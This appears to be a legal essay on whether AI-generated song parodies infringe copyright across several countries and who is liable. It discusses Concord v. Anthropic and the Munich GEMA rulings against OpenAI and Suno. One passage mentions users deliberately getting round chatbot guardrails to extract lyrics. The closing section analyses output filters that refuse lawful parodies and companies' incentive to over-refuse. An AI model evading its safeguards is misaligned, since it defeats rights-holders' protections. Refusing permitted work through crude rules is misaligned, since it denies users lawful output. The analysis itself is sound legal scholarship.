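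| Tribute | Probably infringes | Probably infringes | Uncertain |
| Mash-up | Infringes | Probably infringes | Probably infringes |
| Style lyric | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

In Japan, the parody, the satire and the tribute are weak for the same reasons. Each uses Marlow's image of a tram as a lantern full of rain and other recognisable phrases, so a reader can directly perceive her lyric in the new one. None of the writers sets her words apart as a quotation, and all change the song without her consent. The tribute's kind tone makes no difference, because Marlow does not have to show that it harms her reputation. The writers could follow Tamaki's suggestion and write a new song about a last tram in Marlow's style, but its connection with "Last Tram Home" would be much less obvious.

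The parody has a better chance in South Korea because it makes fun of the song's own sentimentality, the kind of comment the judges could not find in Lee's version. It earns no money and would not replace a song that fans already know. Marlow's strongest argument would be the right of integrity. A court would have to accept, as the judges in 2001 did in principle, that a critical parody can justify some changes the author dislikes.

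The satire mocks a minister rather than Marlow's song, so it has the same problem as Lee's claim to be criticising society. Article 35-5 gives the writer a new argument, especially for unpaid political speech, and the lack of market harm might persuade a court. The tribute could also rely on Article 35-5, but it contains no criticism to justify changing Marlow's words.

In Brazil, the satire closely resembles Tiririca's advertisement. It keeps one whole line of the original, but the other three are mostly new, and it criticises a minister's policy without attacking anyone's private life. The parody makes fun of "Last Tram Home", so Marlow could argue that it discredits her work. But its few jokes about fines and a filthy cold are much gentler than the criticism the court accepted in the *Falha* case.

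The tribute is harder to classify in Brazil. The 2019 panel defined parody broadly enough to include a serious adaptation to a new context. However, the 2022 summary describes irony and criticism as essential to parody, and the tribute has neither. The fan could call it a paraphrase, which Article 47 also permits, but a paraphrase normally restates a work's meaning in different words, and the fan has kept several of Marlow's phrases and given them a new meaning.

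Article 47 does not protect the mash-up because every line in it is a true reproduction. Brazil's act separately allows a new work to include short extracts from existing works, provided that reproducing them is not its main purpose. Half of Marlow's song is not a short extract, and the mash-up contains only reproduced lines.

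## Whether a machine can write a parody, and who answers for it

When a comedian rewrites a song, the same person has the idea, copies the lines and owns the new words. When a chatbot does the writing, the idea may come from the user, the copied lines may come from the company's model, and the new words may have no owner.

### Whether a parody needs a human mind

The argument against machine parody has three premises: parody is a form of comment, a comment needs someone with a view to express, and a language model has no views because it only calculates which words are likely to come next. If all three are true, nothing a model writes can be a parody, however funny it is.

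The second premise is the weakest, because "comment" can mean either something a person does or something a reader finds in a text. Anyone who knows "Last Tram Home" can see that the line about a fine for saving a seat makes fun of the song's romance, even without knowing who or what wrote the line.

The leading American and European tests concern what the audience finds in the text. In *Campbell*, the 2 Live Crew case, the Supreme Court asked whether "a parodic character may reasonably be perceived". The IPKat reports that in *Pelham II*, the EU ruling on pastiche, the Court of Justice made recognition by an informed audience the test and rejected the Advocate General's proposal that a pastiche must be intended to be recognised as an imitation.

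These tests don't settle whether a machine can write a parody, because the judges were dealing with works by people. A court can refuse to investigate a musician's state of mind without deciding that a parody needs no human writer. EU law also requires judges to balance the original author's interests against the parodist's freedom of expression. A model has no such freedom, so a court would have to consider the user's or the company's.

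In their brief in *Concord v. Anthropic*, Concord Music Group and the other music publishers argue that criticism, teaching and the other example purposes in the American fair use statute "all necessarily contemplate different types of human creativity". They add that copyright exists to encourage people to write, and that Claude does not respond to incentives. On this view, fair use should not excuse copying that trains a machine to imitate songwriters.

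The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that American courts have found fair use in image search and plagiarism detection, neither of which produces new human-authored works. It also argues that the publishers overlook the user. Its brief quotes the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who points out that a user must have an idea, express it in a prompt and keep prompting until the result is right.

The foundation has the better argument when the user asks for a parody, because a person is then making the comment even if the model writes the lyrics. The publishers also weaken their position by citing *Warhol*, the Supreme Court's 2023 fair use decision, for the rule that courts should examine "what use was made" rather than what the user intended. But the foundation's examples are mostly artists who used AI for their own projects, and its reply is much less convincing when the user did not know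 that the model would borrow from a song.

The Munich court (LG München I) in *GEMA v. OpenAI* came closest to requiring a human mind. It rejected OpenAI's pastiche defence and held that models are structurally unable to pursue the purpose a lawful quotation requires, such as defending an opinion. But the judges also relied on the lack of artistic content in GEMA's prompts. They would not have needed to do so if a user's prompt could never make a difference, so the ruling leaves some room for a user who asks for a parody.

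### A requested parody and an accidental one

Suppose a user names "Last Tram Home" and asks a model to "write a parody of this song mocking its sentimentality". The model returns the parody from the six test lyrics, and the user posts it. The user chose the song and what to mock about it, read the result and decided to publish it. A comedian who performs a ghostwriter's jokes contributes no more. If a country would allow the same parody from a person, the defence should not fail there because the model lacks a human mind.

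Another user, who has never heard of Ada Marlow, asks for a funny birthday lyric for Colin, a colleague who drives a tram. The model returns:

> The last tram home is a lantern full of rain,  
> And Colin's turning forty on the number six again;  
> The driver hums your name at every stop we pass,  
> So blow the candles out before they fog the glass.

Two of the lines are Marlow's, unchanged. The publishers similarly found unrequested lyrics in Claude's replies, according to Knowing Machines' *Concord v. Anthropic*. Their original complaint cites a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, which Claude answered with lines from "American Pie".

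In the United States, the birthday lyric is not a parody because it makes no comment on Marlow's song. It is also hard to defend as satire because, after *Warhol*, a satirist needs a reason for borrowing, and this user didn't know they were borrowing. The best support for a fair use defense is Judge Eumi Lee's remark at an October hearing, reported by Law360, that AI mash-up lyrics might be fair use.

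Under the EU definition, the user may have published a parody by accident. The birthday lyric evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and is humorous, which is all that *Deckmyn*, the 2014 ruling on parody, requires. The defence would probably still fail at the fair balance stage, because the lyric uses half of Marlow's song and the user could have made the same joke about Colin without it. A British judge who followed the *Only Fools* decision would reject the defence before reaching that stage, because the lyric expresses no opinion.

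A parodist may not have to prove intent, but someone still has to explain why the lyric needed Marlow's words. Only the first user can do so easily.

### Who makes the copy in American law

In the United States, direct infringement, meaning copying by the defendant itself, does not depend on knowledge or fault. Taken literally, that rule would make every internet provider liable for any infringing copies its customers send. American courts therefore require volitional conduct, which means that the defendant must have caused the copying. Running a system that somebody else used to make a copy is not enough.

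A business can be protected when the law treats its customer as the one who made a copy. In a 2008 case, customers of the cable company Cablevision had recorded television programmes on the company's servers. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. The judges distinguished asking a copy shop employee for a photocopy from giving a command that a machine carries out automatically.

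Anthropic's argument that the user is the direct infringer, which PayAuthors summarises, follows the same reasoning. But a chatbot can provide words the user has never seen, whereas a photocopier reproduces the page the customer puts on the glass. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar distinction in a 2014 dissent about online television, writing that video-on-demand services respond to a customer's click as photocopiers do, but that they "choose the content."

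The publishers rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lee. Under that decision, a company acts volitionally if it controls or instigates the copying, or selects the material. The publishers say Anthropic selected the lyrics as training data and built the system that distributes them. They also quote a 2021 ruling that automated steps remain volitional when a company "designed its software to accomplish those tasks" for its own profit.

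Anthropic's selection of training data is good evidence that it made the copies used in training. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made a copy that appears in a particular reply, because collecting billions of web pages does not single out one song. Cablevision had also chosen which channels to carry, and the Second Circuit did not consider that enough to make it the one who copied the programs its customers recorded.

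Responsibility should therefore depend partly on the prompt. If the first user pastes in all four lines of "Last Tram Home" and asks for a parody, the chatbot is most like a photocopier, because the user has provided the words and requested the borrowing. If the user gives only the title, the user has still chosen the song, but the words come from the model. In the birthday example, the user chose neither the song nor the words. The publishers argue that blaming users in such cases would punish them for "infringements they never requested and could not control". This is their strongest argument about volition, and it is hard to see how Anthropic can answer it except by pointing out that the user typed something.

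Lee's answer will matter more because the publishers dropped their claims of contributory and vicarious infringement in April 2026, as Concord Music Group's *Voluntary Dismissal of CI and VI Claims* (2026) confirms. Under those doctrines, a company that doesn't make the copy itself can still be liable for a user's infringement if it knowingly contributes to it, or if it profits from infringement it could have stopped. Wieduwilt attributes a similar withdrawal in the publishers' second suit to a Supreme Court ruling for the internet provider Cox, which made it harder to hold a service responsible for its customers' copying.

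If Lee decides that only users make the copies, the publishers will lose their remaining claim over Claude's replies in the first suit. Songwriters in Marlow's position would then have to sue people like Colin's colleague, who did not know they were copying anything.

In the publishers' second suit, the motions that preceded November's dismissal raised the same distinction between making a copy and being responsible for a copy someone else made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the court to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him because the complaint described only copying by others. Anthropic asked it to dismiss the claim over Claude's replies because the complaint gave no example of an infringing reply. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) describes both requests.

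### Control over the output in Munich

German courts decide who made a copy by asking who had *Tatherrschaft*, a concept from criminal law that means control over the act. The Munich court held that OpenAI had this control because it had selected the training texts, designed the models and caused them to memorise the lyrics. Its models then determined what the replies contained. A user who merely triggered a copy with a prompt was not its maker.

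OpenAI had compared its service to an online radio recorder, where German law treats the customer as the person who makes the recording. The judges rejected the comparison because such a recorder only provides equipment. They applied a separate EU test to the claim that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, and again held OpenAI responsible. Under that test, an intermediary is liable only if it plays a central and deliberate role. The judges considered OpenAI a direct infringer, but added that it would be liable even as an intermediary because it had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised texts.

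The court recognised a possible exception for cases where a user provokes the output, because the company may then lose control of it. The judges did not define provocation, but their emphasis on simple, open prompts suggests they meant prompts in which the user determines the content. A user does this by pasting in a lyric and asking the chatbot to repeat it, or by giving it clues to every word, as OpenAI did with its riddle about a goalkeeper's surname.

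Users who deliberately get round a chatbot's safeguards might also be provoking the output, though the Munich case involved no such users. In the US, the same behaviour could be evidence against the company. An order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) records the publishers' allegation that Anthropic studied users' attempts to avoid its guardrails and found that some succeeded. If true, this would help to prove that Anthropic knew about infringing replies, although the publishers have since dropped the claims that depended on such knowledge.

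Under the Munich test, the company is responsible in the birthday example because the prompt did not refer to Marlow's song. The result is less certain for the requested parody. The user asked for a text based on her song but did not specify which lines to keep, so a German court could still find that the company controlled the copying. If the user had pasted in the lyric, the company would have a better argument that the user controlled it.

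A user who posts the lyric on a web page commits a separate act, even where the company makes the first copy. In the United States, not knowing the song is no defence to infringement, though a court may reduce statutory damages to $200 a work if the user had no reason to suspect infringement. In Germany, Marlow could have the birthday lyric taken down whether or not the user was at fault, but she could claim damages only if the user acted intentionally or negligently.

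### Whether a company can rely on its user's purpose

If the user makes the copy and the parody is fair use, the company is not liable either, because there is no infringement for it to answer for. But if the company makes the copy, it needs its own defence. The user wants to mock Marlow's song, while the company's purpose is to run a paid service.

American copy shops have tried to rely on their customers' purposes and failed. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled against Kinko's, which had sold students course packs of photocopied book extracts assigned by their professors. In 1996 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled eight to five against a Michigan shop that had done the same. The students wanted the extracts for study, but the judges considered the shop's own use, which was to sell copies without paying the licence fees that its competitors paid. They did not decide whether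 the students could have made the copies themselves.

The Supreme Court of Canada took the opposite approach in *CCH*, treating the law library's photocopying as part of the lawyers' research. The library made no profit, but in 2012 the court extended this reasoning to commercial music services, holding that their short previews were fair dealing because customers used them to research what to buy. In another case decided that day, the court warned that a copier cannot hide its own separate purpose behind a customer's.

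A Canadian chatbot company could therefore argue that it copied Marlow's lines only to help its user write a parody. In the United States, a company could answer the copy-shop cases, which look like a serious obstacle, by pointing out that they involved unchanged extracts. The shops had to rely on what students would do with the course packs because nothing in the packs showed a new purpose, whereas a parody's purpose is visible in its words. Acuff-Rose sued 2 Live Crew's record company as well as the group, and the Supreme Court did not ask whether the company had a comment of its own to make.

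An American court should therefore let a chatbot company defend a genuine parody as fair use. Charging for the service counts against the company, as selling records did against 2 Live Crew, but does not rule out the defence. The publishers' best reply is that a record company chooses to release a particular parody, whereas a chatbot company sells lyrics of every kind and has no particular interest in whether any of them is a parody.

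In the EU, the Munich court refused to let OpenAI rely on the private copying exception, because only natural persons can use it and OpenAI was copying on a very large scale. A user who keeps a lyric at home might qualify. The parody exception is not limited to natural persons, so a company could at least invoke it.

None of this helps the company with the birthday lyric. Colin's colleague wanted a joke about a birthday, not a comment on "Last Tram Home", so the company has no parodic purpose to rely on. Even if a company defends the parodies that users request, it may still be liable for lines its chatbot adds to other lyrics unasked.

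### Who owns a generated lyric

In the United States, a lyric written entirely by a machine has no copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, holding that a work's author must be human. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

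A work made with AI can still have copyright after *Thaler*. The appeal judges did not consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had raised that argument too late. The Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control over the result to count as authorship. A user who rewrites the output, or selects and arranges parts of it, can own the copyright in that contribution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reports that the Office has registered more than 6,000 works made with AI.

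In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered a book whose human compilers believed that celestial beings had dictated it. The court found enough human creativity for copyright because the compilers had chosen the questions and helped to arrange the answers, so it did not need to decide who had composed the words. A person who shapes a lyric through many exchanges with a chatbot could make a similar claim, but only to the selection and arrangement.

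The user who asked for a parody of Marlow's song therefore probably doesn't own the result, because that user supplied an idea and copyright does not protect ideas. This is consistent with the argument that the user is the commentator, since choosing what to mock can give a lyric its purpose even though authorship depends on who created the words.

In Britain, by contrast, section 9(3) of the 1988 copyright act says the author of a computer-generated literary work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made. For a chatbot's lyric, that person could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model, and no British court has decided which. In a 2006 case about images in a video game, a judge held that the author was the programmer, not the player, but a player,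 unlike a chatbot user, doesn't describe in words the image he wants.

The British rule is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a literary work be original. Judges now take this to mean that the work reflects its author's own creative choices, and a work with no human author reflects no such choices. The government has proposed abolishing the rule, but it applies unless Parliament repeals it.

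Whether anyone owns the new words in a generated lyric has little bearing on whether the lyric infringes, because an infringement claim is about the words copied from the original. Canada's rule on user-generated content is an exception. A photocopy of "Last Tram Home" has no copyright of its own but still infringes Marlow's copyright. A machine-written parody can also be lawful even if nobody owns it. Other people could then repost its new jokes without the user's permission, but they would need their own defence for repeating Marlow's lines.

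## Which country's law applies to a generated lyric

Suppose a user in Chicago asks a chatbot for the satire, the test lyric in which a transport minister cuts the last tram. A server in the United States generates the lyric, the user posts it on an American web page, and people read it in Munich and Tokyo. Ada Marlow could have claims in all three countries, and a court would judge each claim under a different country's law.

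### Territorial rights and the protecting country

Copyright is territorial, so Marlow has separate copyrights in "Last Tram Home" in different countries. Her German copyright, for example, covers only acts in Germany. The Berne Convention requires each member country to give her the rights it gives its own authors.

Under Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation of 2007, a court judges infringement by "the law of the country for which the protection is claimed", which need not be the country where the court sits. A Munich judge, for example, applies American law to a claim for protection in the United States. The parties cannot contract out of this rule, so a clause in a chatbot's terms of service that selects Californian law does not decide whether a lyric infringes in Germany.

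A court that has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a case, may still have to apply foreign law. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that English judges could hear Lucasfilm's claim under American copyright law against Andrew Ainsworth, an Englishman who had sold replica *Star Wars* helmets to American customers. Lucasfilm's claim under British copyright law failed because the judges did not consider the helmet a sculpture.

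### The satire in Munich and Tokyo

Marlow's lawyers would first work out what happened in each country. The server made a copy in the United States, and the user published it from there. The page also made the lyric available to readers in Germany and Japan.

They would then look for a court. A German court can hear a claim against a foreign defendant if the claimant makes a coherent case that an infringement took place in its district. Marlow could point to the readers in Munich. Japanese courts can hear claims over harm in Japan unless the defendant could not normally have foreseen harm there, but they can dismiss a case if special circumstances would make a trial in Japan unfair.

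The Munich court would apply German law through Article 8. Japan has no equivalent article, but its judges reach a similar result by using the Berne Convention to decide which law governs injunctions and applying the law of the place where the harm occurred to damages. Japanese law would probably still apply even though the server is in the United States. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court held that an American company had infringed Japanese patents by sending software from servers in the United States to users in Japan. That case concerned patents, but it raised the same problem of a foreign server.

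| Country | What happens there | Law | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The server generates the lyric and the user posts it | American | Infringes |
| Germany | People can read the page | German | Lawful parody |
| Japan | People can read the page | Japanese | Infringes |

Marlow would therefore probably lose a claim in Munich over the German readers and win one in Tokyo over the Japanese readers. The German result would not protect the user elsewhere, since it concerns only Marlow's German rights. If the user lived in Munich, Marlow could sue there for infringement in all three countries, because a defendant's home court can usually hear claims about infringements abroad. The judge would then have to apply all three countries' laws to the four lines.

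### How GEMA v. Suno reached a German court

A Munich court applied two countries' laws to the same songs in *GEMA v. Suno*, which it decided on 31 July 2026. GEMA, the royalty society that had already won against OpenAI over memorised lyrics, sued the American company behind the music generator Suno. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA filed the claim on 21 January 2025 and relied on rights in the compositions, not the recordings.

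The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including these songs, which it had extracted from YouTube. It offered the generator in Germany and stored the models on servers there.

GEMA said its claim did not cover lyrics, although they were essential to its tests. Its staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original words and title, and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt repeatedly for each song, making 338 attempts across the six songs, including four for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos". GEMA chose the output for each song that showed the infringement most clearly.

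Suno argued that the words had determined the tune, because their syllables and stresses impose a rhythm and a melodic shape. The judges disagreed, holding that repeating an unchanged prompt did not steer the model and that the music therefore came from what it had memorised. This is good evidence that the models could reproduce the songs, but it doesn't show how often they did so for ordinary users.

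Suno contested the German court's jurisdiction over the training, but not over its acts in Germany. According to CMS, Suno argued that the court had no power to assess fair use. The judges relied on section 131 of Germany's Collecting Societies Act, which lets a collecting society sue an infringer in one court over infringements in several places. The legislature introduced the rule in the 1960s with travelling event organisers in mind, but the judges held that it also covers infringements in different countries, as long as at least one took place in Germany.

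Suno objected that this violated international law. The judges replied that a state may decide disputes about foreign conduct if it has a genuine connection with them, although it may carry out enforcement only within its own territory. GEMA is German, most of the songwriters it represented were German, and the foreign and domestic infringements were closely related. Marlow could not use section 131 herself, because it applies only to collecting societies.

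The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) contrasts this with the English *Getty* case, which partly failed because the training had taken place abroad. But the claims differed, because Getty wanted protection under British law for training it could not show took place in Britain, while GEMA accepted that American law governed training in America.

The judges applied German law to the stored models, the service and its output in Germany, and American law to the training. For the claim under American law, they still used German law to decide whether GEMA owned the rights and how to weigh the evidence, but American law to decide who had the burden of proof.

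### The Munich court's fair use analysis

Suno wanted an independent expert on American law, but the judges refused and did their own research, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. The court's full reasons run to 137 pages, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), with 30 pages on fair use, according to The Freelance.

The judges accepted that training a music generator can be a transformative purpose. But under *Warhol* they had to examine the specific use, and Suno's generator had produced recordings that were substantially similar to the six songs and that people would listen to for the same reason. Suno was a commercial service and had not explained why it needed these particular songs. The judges also noted that the outputs were not parodies.

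The way Suno had obtained the songs also counted against it. Suno had circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher, a frequently changing code that hides the addresses of its media files. The judges held that this broke American law and showed bad faith, which in their view weighs heavily against fair use but does not rule it out. They acknowledged that American judges disagree about whether bad faith matters.

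The second factor, the nature of the works, favoured GEMA because the songs were creative. On the third, the amount copied, Suno relied on American cases that had allowed copying whole works as a hidden step, for instance to find out how a computer program operates. The judges replied that these songs had not stayed hidden, since recognisable versions had reached the public. Suno had also argued that it needed whole songs because a model cannot learn from fragments how a song develops over several minutes, but this did not explain why it needed these particular songs.

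GEMA based its market-harm argument on the market for music that people listen to and expressly left out the market for training licences. The court therefore did not have to consider the lost-fee argument that the California judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both rejected. It held that the generated versions could replace the originals and that Suno had failed to prove otherwise. Suno had about 2.2 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges thought the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match.

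LG München I distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* mainly because neither case involved infringing output. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract training text had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from a book. The distinction is sound, since both California judges had left open the possibility of a different result if the output infringed.

The judges' reasoning is weaker on two other points. The figure of 2.2 million covers visitors in general, including any who never paste in the words of a hit. The judges also cited online tutorials and forum posts about making cover versions with Suno, which are evidence that people do this but don't establish how common it is.

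The court also described Suno's part in producing the output as a "material contribution" that amounted to direct infringement, though American courts usually use that phrase for contributory infringement. In that passage, the judges cited a treatise but did not discuss the volitional conduct cases, which American courts use to decide whether a company or its user made a copy. The omission matters less because GEMA was suing over the training copies and used the output only as evidence, but the judges' view of the output still influenced nearly every factor.

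### The orders and the reaction

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train a music generator, storing them in its models in Germany, and offering them to the German public through its service. It also banned the altered versions that GEMA had submitted. Each violation could cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must disclose its use of four of the songs and the resulting revenue, and pay damages for them. GEMA could not claim disclosure or damages for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", because one of the songs' three writers had not signed GEMA's agreement.

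To ban the training, the Munich judges also had to apply the American rule that an injunction is at the judge's discretion. They found that money alone would not be enough, because nobody could recall the copies or predict how often Suno would generate the songs in future. They considered the ban fair because GEMA was willing to sell Suno a licence.

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the ruling as confirmation that AI companies need licences from GEMA even under American law. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* gives a narrower account, in which unlicensed training infringes if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. This account fits the judgment better, because the judges accepted that training can be fair use and said that not all models memorise their training data.

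A German court held Suno liable under American copyright law for training its models. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the decision the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create German copyright liability, which is not strictly accurate because the liability for training was American. The distinction matters to developers because, if Suno had trained its models in Japan, the same court would have had to apply Japan's much more permissive training exception. German law would still have governed any songs stored in the models in Germany.

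Pinsent Masons reports that some copyright experts still dispute that a model stores the works it was trained on, as they did after the OpenAI ruling. Suno argued that it had done enough by meeting the copyright duties in the EU's AI Act, but complying with the act is no defence, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

Reed Smith also stresses that the judgment is not final. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that Suno intended to explore all its options, including an appeal. GEMA may provisionally enforce the four bans if it provides security of €150,000 for each.

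The ruling does not decide whether a generated lyric infringes, but a royalty society with rights in lyrics could use the same route to bring an American training claim to Munich. Its evidence might be stronger than in the Suno case, where Suno could argue that GEMA had supplied the words and so shaped the music. The operator of a chatbot that returns a whole lyric in response to its title could not argue this.

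### How far American courts reach

American courts also start from the principle that copyright is territorial. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathé* (1994), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a company does not infringe American copyright by authorising, from the United States, copying done entirely abroad.

The principle protects chatbot companies less than it seems to, because many of their servers are in the United States. If a server there makes an infringing copy of a lyric, American law covers that copy even if all its readers are abroad. In a dispute over news footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the Ninth Circuit also allowed a copyright owner to claim the profits a defendant had earned abroad from copies made in the United States. Claiming profits would be little use against the user who posted the satire for free. A company's profits are larger, but Marlow would have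 to link some of them to the infringement.

A company can infringe American copyright even if its servers are abroad. In *Spanski Enterprises v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against Poland's public broadcaster, which had streamed 51 television episodes from Poland to viewers in the United States. The broadcaster had the technology to block those viewers but had not applied it to these episodes. It had to pay about $3 million. By the same reasoning, the operator of a chatbot run entirely from Europe could infringe American copyright if the chatbot showed a lyric to someone in Chicago.

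The court must also have power over the foreign defendant. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit allowed a Californian music company to sue a Vietnamese company that had offered its Zing MP3 app to American users. A foreigner who posts a lyric that some Americans happen to read has a better argument for keeping the case out of an American court.

### Enforcing a judgment abroad

If the user in Chicago has no money or property in Japan and ignores the Tokyo judgment, Marlow will have to ask an American court to enforce it. There is no general treaty to help her. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes intellectual property. Most American states have a statute for enforcing foreign money judgments, but it does not cover fines or orders to stop doing something.

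GEMA would also struggle to enforce the order on training in the United States, because a fine would go to the German state and an American court is unlikely to collect it. GEMA's leverage comes mainly from Suno's European business. German courts can seize Suno's assets in Germany, and other EU countries must generally enforce German judgments.

A judgment won in one country may be unenforceable in another. Before suing in England, Lucasfilm had won $20 million against Ainsworth in California, where he did not defend the case. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because he had not been present in the United States, and selling through a website did not count as presence.

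An American court can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with basic American principles. In *Sarl Louis Feraud v. Viewfinder* (2007), two French fashion houses wanted a New York court to enforce French judgments against a website that had published photographs of their shows. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the lower court first had to consider whether American law, including fair use, would have protected the website. If American law would have protected it and French law gave no comparable protection, enforcing the judgments could violate American free speech principles.

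A Tokyo judgment against the parody of Marlow's song would be open to this objection, because the parody is very probably fair use in the United States and Japan has no parody exception. The objection is weaker for the satire, which would probably infringe in the United States too, and for GEMA's claim over training, since the Munich judges applied fair use themselves. Suno could still argue that they applied it wrongly, but courts that enforce foreign judgments do not normally retry the case.

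### Safeguards, licences and country limits

AI companies have tried to avoid such disputes by stopping their systems from returning protected lyrics. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic* that resolved part of the publishers' request for an injunction. Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails against lyrics in its current models and apply them to new ones. It may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers report a failure, the company must investigate and respond, and Lee can settle any dispute. The agreement did not resolve whether Claude's earlier replies infringed copyright.

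Suno told the Munich court, LG München I, that its filters reliably stop users from entering protected lyrics word for word. It also restricts artists' names and uploaded audio, and it takes complaints about infringing songs. GEMA replied that these measures were not in place when it sued and that they did nothing about songs already stored in the models. The court mentions a Reddit post from February 2025, a month after GEMA filed its claim, in which a user was surprised to get an error message after entering an existing song's words.

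A licence can cover uses that a filter can't address, including the copies inside a model. GEMA's agreements with the songwriters in the Suno case let it license training, AI output and adaptations of their songs. In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay 30% of their net income from generated music. The Swedish society STIM introduced its own AI licence in 2025. Later that year, Universal Music settled its American lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Suno. Both deals provided for new services based on licensed music.

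These deals do not amount to a worldwide licence, because rights in a song are often divided by country and type of use. Suno argued that GEMA had passed its online rights to a joint European licensing body and its American rights to the Harry Fox Agency, which licenses songs in the United States. The judges rejected both arguments, but a company that wants to pay may still have to find out who holds the relevant rights in every song.

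A company can also limit its service by country. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month in 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. Suno could comply with most of the Munich orders by leaving Germany and removing its models from servers there, but not with the order on training, which concerns copies made in the United States. A country limit controls only where the company delivers a chatbot's lyrics, so a user in Chicago can still post them where people in Tokyo can read them.

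### One filter for the whole world

A company that wanted a single worldwide setting for its filter could apply the strictest law everywhere, which for the six test lyrics is Japan's. The filter would allow the style lyric and block the other five, including the parody, which is probably lawful in the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Brazil.

The filters that companies describe are cruder, because they look for existing lyrics without applying any country's law. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that repeats eight or more consecutive words of a protected song. It would block the copy, the parody, the satire and the mash-up, since each contains Marlow's ten-word opening line. It would allow the tribute, which repeats no more than four of her words in a row. An American company using this filter would block the parody, which is very probably fair use, and allow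 the tribute, which probably isn't.

A lower threshold would catch the tribute but also block more lyrics that share only a stock phrase with a song. A higher threshold would allow the parody and the satire, along with copies of any single line. No threshold can separate the parody from the satire, because both keep the same opening line and differ in what the joke is about.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often chatbots refuse lawful parodies. The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' test of older chatbots. Two of them refused every request in English for English lyrics, but the test did not include parodies.

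YouTube reported that Content ID, its system for matching uploads against protected works, made more than 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims but won about 60% of those disputes, which amounts to some 2.2 million mistaken claims. A filter with a low rate of known errors can therefore still block or penalise many lawful works. The figures don't show how many of the uploads were parodies, or how many uploaders had a good defence and never used it.

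Chatbot users have less protection for parody than people who upload to YouTube. Article 17(7) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive protects parodies that users upload to sharing platforms. It probably doesn't require a chatbot to write them, though it might apply to the part of Suno's service where users publish their songs. A company may have to pay damages if it returns an infringing lyric but usually owes the user nothing if it refuses a lawful parody, so it has a financial reason to refuse in doubtful cases.

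Separate settings for each country would reduce the problem. A company could offer the parody to users in Chicago and Munich and withhold it in Tokyo, as video services already do with films. It would still need a way to recognise parody. It could consider the user's request as well as the generated lyric, since a request to mock a song's sentimentality is good evidence of a parodic purpose. The company could then use the model to assess whether the lyric carries out that purpose, although the assessment would sometimes be wrong.
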